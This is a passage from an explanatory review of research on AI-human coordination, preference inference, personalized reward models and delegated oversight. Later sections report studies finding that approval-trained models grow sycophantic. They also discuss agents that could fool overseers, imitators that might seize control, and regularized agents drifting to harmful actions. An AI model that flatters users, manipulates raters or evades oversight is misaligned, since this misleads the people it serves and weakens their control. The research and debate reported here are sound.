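The comparison put the human-model approach at a disadvantage, however. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the stand-in person. Their study shows that varied partners can beat a human model built from very little data, a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

A pool of self-play agents can also fail to represent whole types of people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) similarly found that simulated populations may not cover the range of human players.

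One response is to search for the partners that an agent handles worst. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, first train a model that can generate many kinds of cooperative partner. A second program then picks the partners with the highest regret:

regret = score of the partner with its own copy − score of the partner with the agent.

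In the two-route game, a partner that always takes B scores 6 with its copy and 0 with an agent that always takes A, so its regret is 6 and it is worth training with. A partner that can't score with anyone has a regret of 0. Using regret alone would still reward a partner that cooperates with its copies and sabotages everyone else. The researchers prevent this by freezing the generating model, which has learned only from cooperative play.

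### Recent tests with real people

Chaudhary and colleagues report better teamwork with real people than earlier methods, and their five baselines include one from the 2019 Overcooked study. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played with four agents. One adapted by using the record of earlier play as input, two had trained with varied partners, and one imitated people. Half the participants preferred the adaptive agent. This was not a direct test of human-aware training, because the imitation agent was not trained to respond to people.

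The newest of these studies combines varied partners with varied kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained partners by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained an agent called CECP with them. CECP must also predict the next state of the game, which requires predicting its partner's move. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, CECP outscored five rival methods, including fictitious co-play, even though four of them had been trained in those kitchens and CECP had not.

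CECP also seems to estimate how skilled its partner is. A simple classifier could predict the partner's training stage from the agent's internal numbers, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When there were two partly filled pots, the agent put its onion in the nearest one if the partner was well trained. With a weaker partner, it completed the other pot so that the team would get at least one soup. For human partners, the estimate loosely matched the experience they reported.

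CECP's lead is more likely to come from the varied kitchens and the prediction task than from greater variety among its partners. Performance with unfamiliar AI partners fell when the researchers removed the prediction task. By their own measure, CECP's pool of partners was about as varied as fictitious co-play's and less varied than another rival method's.

These results favor varied partners in Overcooked, but none of the six agents in the CECP test had trained on human data. We still need a test with real people that includes an agent trained on a large body of human play. A middle way may be to build simulated partners from known limits on human perception and movement, as *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) does. These partners behave somewhat like real players but vary less, and the planned test with people has not yet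 been done.

### A strong engine with a weak teammate

Chess has a much better human model than Overcooked. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, used Maia's 1100 network as the junior member of a team and a strong engine as the senior member. They tried two formats:

- **Tag team.** Before each move, a coin flip decides whether the senior or the junior plays it, and they can't consult.
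- **Hand and brain.** The senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses a move with it.

The opposing team always paired the same junior with Leela, which is rated about 3050 in this setup. The researchers built three alternative seniors. Tree adds search to Maia, so it looks ahead through moves that a player like its partner would make. Expector uses Leela to evaluate positions but averages over what its partner and opponents are likely to do. In the tag-team format, it looks two half-moves ahead and considers all four combinations of who might play them. Attuned is a copy of Leela fine-tuned on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

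The table gives each senior's share of the points. The last column is for ordinary chess without juniors, using the tag-team versions.

| Senior | Tag team against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–57% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three specialized seniors beat Leela when each was paired with a junior, but lost heavily to it when playing alone. Being weaker did not in itself help, since Maia did badly as a senior. Leela chooses moves that work if Leela also plays the follow-up, but in tag team Maia has to play about half of the follow-ups. In those games, Expector's moves gave up an average of 0.21 percentage points more winning probability than Leela's, but its junior's moves gave up 0.84 points less than those of Leela's junior.

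Expector can help its own junior or set traps for the opposing one. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped scored 57%. Much of Expector's advantage therefore came from exploiting a weak opponent, which isn't possible in a purely cooperative task.

The seniors also depended on having the right model of the juniors. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the 1100 juniors with 1900 ones, the Tree senior built for 1100 fell to 41.5% in tag team, and the Attuned senior built for 1100 fell to 37.5% in hand and brain. They suspect that the seniors kept setting traps that the stronger junior didn't fall for. The seniors built for 1900 were more cautious and still beat Leela's team when paired with the 1100 juniors. Matching the junior's strength wasn't enough either, since Expector and Attuned each scored only 44% with a weakened Stockfish that played about as well as Maia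 1100.

Modelling the individual teammate improved results further. With a junior fine-tuned to imitate one player rated 1650, an Expector that used a general model of 1900-rated players scored 57%, and one that used the model of that player scored 68%. But the second Expector had an exact copy of its teammate, which no one could have of a real person. All the juniors were programs, so the results don't show how well the seniors would work with people.

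### Allies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They give their orders at the same time and usually need help from rivals to make progress. In the version without messages, players can signal only through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbor's army. The game allows far more conventions than a small kitchen does, and an agent that learns from scratch may settle on ones that no person uses.

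Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built two agents, both called Diplodocus, that combine human data with self-play. They extended Jacob and colleagues' human-regularized search, which penalizes departures from a policy trained to imitate human play. The penalty varies during training, so some simulated players stay close to that policy and others play more to win. In real games, Diplodocus models the other players as such a mixture but applies only a small penalty to its own moves, so it can plan for roughly human play without having to copy it.

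The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. A player's score depends on how many supply centers they hold at the end, and the average score is one-seventh, or about 14%.

| Agent | Average score with people | Average score among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 28% |
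| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot, trained as a best response to the cloned human policy | 23% | 18% |
| DORA, trained by self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

Both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. But the standard errors in the games with people are three to four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The evidence that it is better than BRBot is stronger in the games among AI agents, where the standard error is one percentage point. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its result with six people is a clear example of self-play failing to carry over.

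Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as their preferred partner, but they disagreed about which one. One expert noticed that BRBot signaled friendship to every neighbor at once, so the neighbors learned nothing from it. Another found that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it.

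The case for human data is stronger in Diplomacy than in Overcooked. Training from random starting weights can easily produce cooks who circle a kitchen in either direction, but it may never produce the signals that Diplomacy players use. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method might need an unrealistically large pool of partners in more complex games.

### When the model is wrong or the person changes

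An agent trained against a human model can learn to rely on the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance that the person in the two-route game takes A, but the true chance is 20%. The agent expects 4 points from A and 3.6 from B, so it takes A and earns an average of 2 points instead of the 4.8 it would have earned from B. In a longer game, training can make this worse because it reinforces whatever behavior works well with the model, including behavior that works only because the model is wrong.

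In the kitchen game, Carroll and colleagues found that a planning program did well when they gave it the exact policy of the stand-in person. When it planned with the other cloned model instead, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that a best response to the cloned policy relies on the clone making blunders that real people are less likely to make.

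People also adapt to their partners, which a fixed model can't do. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agents kept trying to carry soup along a particular path even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to move. Carroll and colleagues think their human-aware agent had a smaller lead with people than with the stand-in partly because people made up for some of the self-play agents' faults.

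An agent that fits a person's current habits can also miss a better arrangement. Suppose a person who takes A 20% of the time would switch to A for good after five rounds with a partner who always takes A. Over 20 rounds, the team would earn 160 points, with 10 before the switch and 150 after it. If the agent always takes B and the person immediately does the same, they earn 120. But if the agent keeps taking A and the person never switches, they earn only 40. Always taking A is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a switch is above two-thirds, and a model of the person's present choices can't estimate that chance.

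People may also behave differently with an AI partner than they do with each other. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI tended to deliver the dishes rather than fill the pots, although this didn't change the team's score. A model trained to imitate how people play with each other could miss such a shift.

*NestRL* (2026) addresses the problem by training an agent to work with partners who also adapt. In its study with 25 people, the delivery rate rose over successive games. The participants were also gaining practice, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the agent contributed.

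How long people have to adapt may affect which agent looks best. The CECP study gave each person a single short game with each agent, so it mostly measured first encounters. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) had people herd moving targets with an AI partner and excluded the first six trials so that people could get used to their partner. A stubborn but predictable agent would have a better chance of doing well after that kind of practice.

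## Inferring what a person wants from what the person does

In Overcooked and chess, researchers told the agent what the team was trying to achieve. Outside games, an assistant usually has to work out the goal as well, and the obvious evidence is the person's behavior. That evidence can mislead even when the assistant predicts the behavior perfectly. In the invented position with the check, an exact model of 1100-rated players predicts that most of them will make the capture that loses the queen. A program that took every choice as evidence of what the player wanted would infer that most of them wanted to lose their queens, and it might act on that inference.

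A model may learn what a person will choose, what they want, or what they would endorse on reflection. These can differ. A chess beginner who wants to win may still choose a capture that loses the game. A player who wants one more blitz game at two in the morning may agree the next day that going to bed would have been better.

### The noisy-choice model

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains someone's behavior. It usually assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

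P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the value of action a to the person in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a large β the person almost always picks the best one. With two actions, the formula has the same form as the Elo formula, and the probability of picking the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is its value minus the other's.

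Suppose a person chooses A over B 88% of the time. At least three explanations fit equally well.

| β | Value of A minus value of B | Probability of choosing A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | Strongly prefers A, chooses rather unreliably |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | Mildly prefers A, chooses more reliably |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | Prefers B, tends to choose the worse option |

An assistant choosing for this person alone should pick A if β is 1 or 2 and B if β is −1. The size of the gap matters only when the assistant has to weigh it against a drawback or another person's wishes.

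A negative β fits the beginners well. With the engine's values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20 for the three moves, β = −2.8 predicts shares of 15%, 23% and 62%, close to the players' 15%, 25% and 60%. Someone losing on purpose to lower their rating might play like this. If β is fixed at 1 instead, the capture has to be worth ln(0.60/0.15) = 1.39 more to the player than stepping aside. Both accounts are wrong about players who want to win but misjudge the capture, because the model allows for random errors but not for a mistake that most people make.

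According to earlier theory summarized in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), even with unlimited data, assuming noisy choice reliably leads to the right behavior only if people take the best action most often. The queen capture violates that condition, and the method's output does not reveal the violation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of choice still produces a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

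*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a program could misread what a person wants. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the program attributes the delay to impatience when the real cause was a bad time estimate, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

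### Why more observation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and limits. The planner turns the reward function into behavior, described by the policy π = p(R). They assume that the observer already knows π in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

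For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly this policy. The simplest ignores its input and always returns π. Behavior alone therefore rules out no goals. These pairs all fit perfectly:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything, so the person wants nothing;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person wanted every mistake;
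- the true planner and the true reward function, both with their signs reversed, so the person is trying to fail and is bad at it.

The choice between reward functions that fit a person's behavior matters a great deal. Whatever an assistant does, its shortfall under at least one of them is half or more of the largest shortfall possible.

When many explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner in any of these pairs on its reward function produces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The first two pairs above add only a few lines of code to π, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing both signs in the true pair adds almost nothing to its length.

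A realistic account of a person should be longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer but do not prove it, and their whole result assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. Still, the reversed pair alone shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose.

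Inferring what a person wants from what the person does requires a normative assumption, a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions constantly. Any chess coach would assume that a pupil wants to keep the queen. Economists make assumptions too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can recover the reward exactly if they know some policy that earns zero on average in every situation. One such assumption would be that doing nothing is worth nothing, but someone has to supply it.

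Examining the reasoning behind a decision could also help show what a person wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and believe her strong cards will win, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases but reaches it through different steps. Reading those steps in a human brain would require knowing what the brain's signals mean.

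### Learning how people err when the goal is known

An observer can start with tasks where the goal is known. If the observer knows a pupil is trying to win, the observer can learn from the pupil's mistakes how they plan, then use that to infer their goal in tasks where it is unclear. Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated walkers in small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly, while others saw only nearby rewards, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version.

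A neural network learned how the walkers plan from 7,000 records with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by the share of the available true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following it. Learning how the walkers plan recovered 89.5% on average, while assuming noisy choice recovered 79.7% and assuming perfect choice recovered 67.0%. A version that had no known rewards, and started by assuming that walkers plan almost perfectly, recovered 86.4%.

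Their appendix shows how far prediction and understanding can diverge. These are the results for the walker that planned perfectly:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly in new grids | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and goals learned together, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner learned from known goals | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner, not learned | 25.7% | 98.1% |

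The best predictor had learned almost nothing about the goal, which the worst predictor had recovered almost completely. Accuracy is an imperfect measure because several actions are often equally good, but that doesn't make the first method's 2.6% a good result.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network lost more by planning approximately than it gained by learning the biases. Their results support this for walkers without noise, where the exact planner recovered 96% on average and the learned one 87%. For noisy walkers, however, the exact planner recovered only 48% and the learned one 92%. People's choices are noisy, so the results may favor learning more than the paper's conclusion suggests, though an exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better than both.

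Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer reward directly from behavior, without a planner. On the same kind of grids, this came close to the maximum for every type of walker. They also tested a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations that showed it reaching toward a target but never picking anything up. An arm trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures moved an object 82% of the way to its goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

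This works only if the later behavior is of the same kind as the behavior in training. Researchers know a person's goal mainly when they have set the task themselves, and Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a person's blunders at chess may reveal little about how they misjudge a loan.

A person's bias can even help an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with a reward in each of two directions. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which lets the observer infer which one it is.

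### Limited planning instead of noise

Another way to model mistakes is to assume that people stop thinking too early. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out a flaw in the noisy-choice model, which bases an action's probability on its true value and leaves out how hard that value is to work out. Suppose someone prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes for it when the route is easy to find, but goes for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. If the route to the orange star is equally long in both cases, the noisy-choice model can't explain the switch.

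Their model gives each person a range of possible planning budgets, such as the number of steps they look ahead:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) π(a | s; R, b).

Here b is the budget, and the model averages over budgets because they are unobserved. Averaging takes little computation, because a search five steps deep includes the search four steps deep.

In the queen capture example, a player who looks only one half-move ahead 60% of the time, and far enough to see the danger the other 40%, will make the capture 60% of the time, even though they always want to win. An assistant that models the player this way would show them the opponent's reply to the capture.

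In a maze with five exits, the model had to infer how much an agent valued each exit and how far ahead the agent looked. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-choice model, and its estimates of how far ahead they looked were almost perfect. But the test conditions were ideal for the model, because the researchers had generated the agents with the same kind of search that it assumes.

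The gains were much smaller with people. In a game where one player describes a color and another picks it out, the budget model did about as well as the noisy one. In chess, the budget model matched 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for a model that adjusted how closely the search follows human habits and 42.06% for imitation without search. The inferred budgets were sensible, growing with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas assumed that everyone wants to win, so they estimated the value of chess positions first and then held it fixed. The chess result therefore shows how to infer a person's limits when the goal is known, which is easier than inferring both.

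### Asking the person

An assistant can also ask the person what they want. If every demonstration shows a robot carrying a cup both slowly and upright, the robot can't infer which of the two matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes detecting gaps like this and asking about them.

Answering a question is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. People may want to please the questioner, and the order of the questions can change what they say about their values. Using answers as evidence requires assuming that people are mostly honest and know themselves fairly well, which is a much weaker assumption than that every action is deliberate.

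Some stated preferences are also stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had described two years earlier how they wanted AI to behave. When shown their own words, 92% agreed that they still reflected their preferences, although nearly half chose to edit them.

The participants then talked with four language models without knowing which was which. In 72% of cases, the model they rated highest was also the one they would pay the most for. But their explicit judgments matched their behavior, such as which model they spoke to first or wrote to most, only about 30–39% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A company that inferred people's favorites from their attention would therefore often be wrong. The participants also rated methods that use ratings or stated preferences as more acceptable (74 out of 100 on average) than methods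 that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits (53).

It is harder to learn what people would endorse on reflection, because nobody has a record of it. Philosophers have proposed procedures such as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider all such proposals underdefined and disputed. The system studying people's choices can also cause those choices. If a manipulative advertisement makes people buy a product, a naive learner infers that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides people's goals when it puts them in situations where their choices serve those goals badly. An observer must already know the goals to apply this definition.

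### How language models learn from comparisons

Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses they prefer. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to response y to prompt x. The standard version, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

The reward model is the noisy-choice model with two options and β = 1. Training minimizes its log loss on people's choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If most raters share a mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference, just as a naive observer does with the queen capture.

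Pooling ratings from many people also hides how their preferences differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model gives both responses about the same score, which helps neither user.

Comparisons can also hide how much people care. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 3 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The larger group picks A 95% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A wins 57% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But B has the higher average value, at 4.0 compared with 1.8 for A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average divided by the average achieved. Here it is 4.0 / 1.8, or about 2.2. The paper describes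 the shared reward model as representing a "mythical user."

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard training combines raters' preferences using a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks options by how well they do against all the others. As in elections, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Reward models for one person

An individual reward model predicts which response one particular person would prefer. The main difficulty is that there is little data about each person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) filtered two datasets for this purpose, and the median user had supplied only 7 comparisons in one and 22 in the other. Researchers therefore share most of the model across people and fit only a small part to each person, as they do for chess players with few games. *One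 Adapts to Any* (2026) also trains the shared part to adapt well to new users from a few examples.

Kirk and colleagues used a method that needs no separate reward model. In human-regularized search, the new policy was π = τ exp(Q/λ) / Z, where τ was the original policy. Solving for the value gives

Q = λ ln(π / τ) + λ ln Z,

and the last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The change in a response's probability during fine-tuning therefore implies a reward for it. Training raises this implied reward for the responses people preferred and lowers it for those they rejected. For the individual version, the researchers added an embedding for each person, built as a weighted mixture of shared vectors. Part of the training used a generic embedding instead, which serves for people the model has never met.

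They compared this with the original model, the original model with a description of the person in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned on everyone's preferences.

| Model | Share of trials in which people chose its first response | Rating after a conversation, compared with the original model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
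| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Original model with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled preferences account for three-quarters of the best model's gain in ratings. Response length explains some of the other differences in the table, because people favored longer responses and the prompted models wrote the shortest ones. The model with individual embeddings kept a significant lead over the original after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

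*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of responses. One response in each pair met a particular user's needs, and the other was written to avoid meeting them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 72–76% accuracy in the three subject areas without seeing any information about the user. Reward models fine-tuned for personalization scored 49–68%, but they were at a disadvantage because they used a smaller base model and the benchmark had only one question per user. Human raters also found the responses that met the user's needs more helpful in general, so a model could often choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

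Many other tests use invented users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) had GPT-4o play people with given traits, and one of the benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) builds its users by combining existing reward models. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as people did. But it picked the individual's favorite only 32% of the time, or 40% when it read that person's real conversations instead. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to show which method is better on average, but not how well a method fits a real person.

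### When personalization becomes flattery

A model trained on approval may learn to flatter. Kirk and colleagues found that both fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the others, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and did more to form a relationship with the user. Individual embeddings can't be the only cause, since the pooled model changed too. People's ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, after adjusting for length and other traits.

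Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether human raters teach models to agree too readily. Across three datasets, raters preferred the more agreeable response more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when agreement was appropriate. The exceptions varied by dataset. When users made invalid moral claims, raters favored agreement by 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly opposed it in another.

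A description of the user had a clearer effect. Adding a matching profile just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to how the profile fitted the message. The users were synthetic and the messages were written to invite flattery, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not treat the figure as an estimate for everyday use.

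Other results are mixed. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), most of nine models gave more emotional support when they had personal information, but did not consistently change whom they blamed in moral disputes. When people asked for open-ended advice, the personalized responses were less likely to accept how the user framed the problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed with users more when they had a stored profile of the user, and mirrored the user's views more when the context revealed more about them. GPT-5.1 showed no such increase from user context. Constant mirroring could narrow the range of views people encounter, but measuring that would require following real users over time.

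## Letting a predicted judgment stand in for a person's own

People can't check every action of a system that works faster than they can read. A coding agent may run thousands of commands in a day, and each request for permission stops the work until someone answers. A developer can instead have a model predict what a given overseer would approve, let the system act on the prediction, and send only the uncertain cases to the overseer. The prediction then usually replaces the overseer's decision, so a wrong prediction can cause harm directly.

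### When to ask

Suppose the model estimates the probability p that the overseer would approve each action. The system goes ahead if p is above a threshold and otherwise asks the overseer. In this invented example of a day with 10,000 actions, the estimates are right on average.

| Predicted chance of approval | Actions | Actions the overseer would reject |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9,000 | 9 |
| 98% | 800 | 16 |
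| 80% | 150 | 30 |
| 40% | 50 | 30 |

If the system never asks, it takes 85 actions that the overseer would have rejected. With a threshold of 50%, the overseer answers 50 questions and the system still takes 55 unwanted actions. Raising the threshold to 90% increases the questions to 200 and reduces the unwanted actions to 25. At 99%, there are 1,000 questions and 9 unwanted actions. More than half of the first 50 questions stop an unwanted action, but asking about the remaining 9,000 actions would stop only one unwanted action per thousand questions.

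The right threshold for acting without asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose asking takes one minute, repairing an unwanted action takes an hour, and p is the probability that the person wants the action. Asking then saves time on average when 60(1 − p) > 1, which means p is below about 98.3%. Nobody can restore a deleted database that has no backup, so actions like that need a much higher threshold.

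A system that consults the person only when its confidence falls below a threshold will miss its confident mistakes. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed consulting the person at random instead. For each decision, the system consults the person with a small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it does, it acts on its prediction of what the person would answer if consulted. Because the system doesn't wait for the real answer, the person can spend hours on it, and the system learns to predict careful judgments instead of hasty ones. Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, every failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight.

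A single system that takes 10,000 actions a day and asks about 0.001% of them would ask one question every ten days, and would need about 27 years to collect 1,000 answers. Christiano suggests that many similar systems could share their answers, and accepts that a weak predictor would have to ask regularly.

### Seeking approval, or copying the person

Christiano has also compared two ways of using such predictions. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects the person to rate most highly after long thought. A copycat predicts what the person would do and does that. The approval-directed agent can outperform the person, because people can recognize good ideas they would not have had. A chess player might miss a quiet defensive move but approve of it once somebody explains it. However, a search for the highest predicted rating can find actions the person would rate highly by mistake.

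In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano considers approval more suitable for weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and copying more suitable for systems powerful enough to do it well. Real systems may be able to manipulate a person but not to imitate one, in which case neither method would suit them.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It starts with a weighted list of possible models of the person and updates the weights whenever it sees the person act. It uses only the models that pass a threshold: a model's weight must be at least α times the combined weight of that model and all likelier ones. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives.

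Suppose two models remain. One gives action A a probability of 70% and B 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator picks A with a probability of 50% and B with a probability of 30%. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks the person to choose. It asks more often when the models disagree more.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features, such as Michelin stars, and quits once the recommendations clearly follow some other mix. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

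Their first theorem limits how much the imitator asks:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Here θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the true model's starting weight. Because the sum is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, though it may never stop. In a second theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the serious ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the person would choose it. They use this to derive a bound on the probability of disasters. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

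A smaller α makes the imitator safer but allows more questions. In the restaurant example, |A| is 17 and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If the half-million models start with equal weights, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The left-hand side can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in this example, although the imitator did well.

The theorems also assume that the list includes an exact model of the person, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. Developers have to set α well below w without knowing w. The result about disasters assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Somebody must always be available to answer.

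### Is imitation safer than optimization?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes it to imitate them well. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents that developers train to be as competent as possible.

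Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments. One is that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler idea and pursue goals by extreme means. They reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like optimal planning, so a good predictor would learn the difference. Another is that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that a part of the system that makes these choices might seek power to improve its predictions. They reply that this part has only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so there is no reason for it to model effects on the outside world.

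These replies are strongest for situations like those in the training data. A contributor to the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would have the same problem. No record shows how an ordinary person would behave with the speed and reach of an advanced AI system.

Imitation also limits ability. The original Maia networks played better than the people they learned from, but an imitator can also end up far less capable than the person it copies. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. The robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because that matches the person in 5% of trials, while stacking the blocks slowly never does.

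Christiano's partial solution is for the person to work in a way that the machine can copy, in this case by stacking slowly. This restricts the machine to methods that both can use, so it fails when they share none, for example when the person can only walk across a room and the machine can only crawl.

Developers can raise the limit by rewarding good results while penalizing departures from human behavior, as human-regularized search does in chess. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail when the human policy is a learned approximation. Under the formula π = τ exp(Q/λ) / Z, the new policy never takes an action whose human probability τ is zero, but a learned imitator rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.001 to a harmful action that the person would never take, and the reward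 for that action is mistakenly 10λ higher than for the usual one. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the new policy takes the harmful action 96% of the time.

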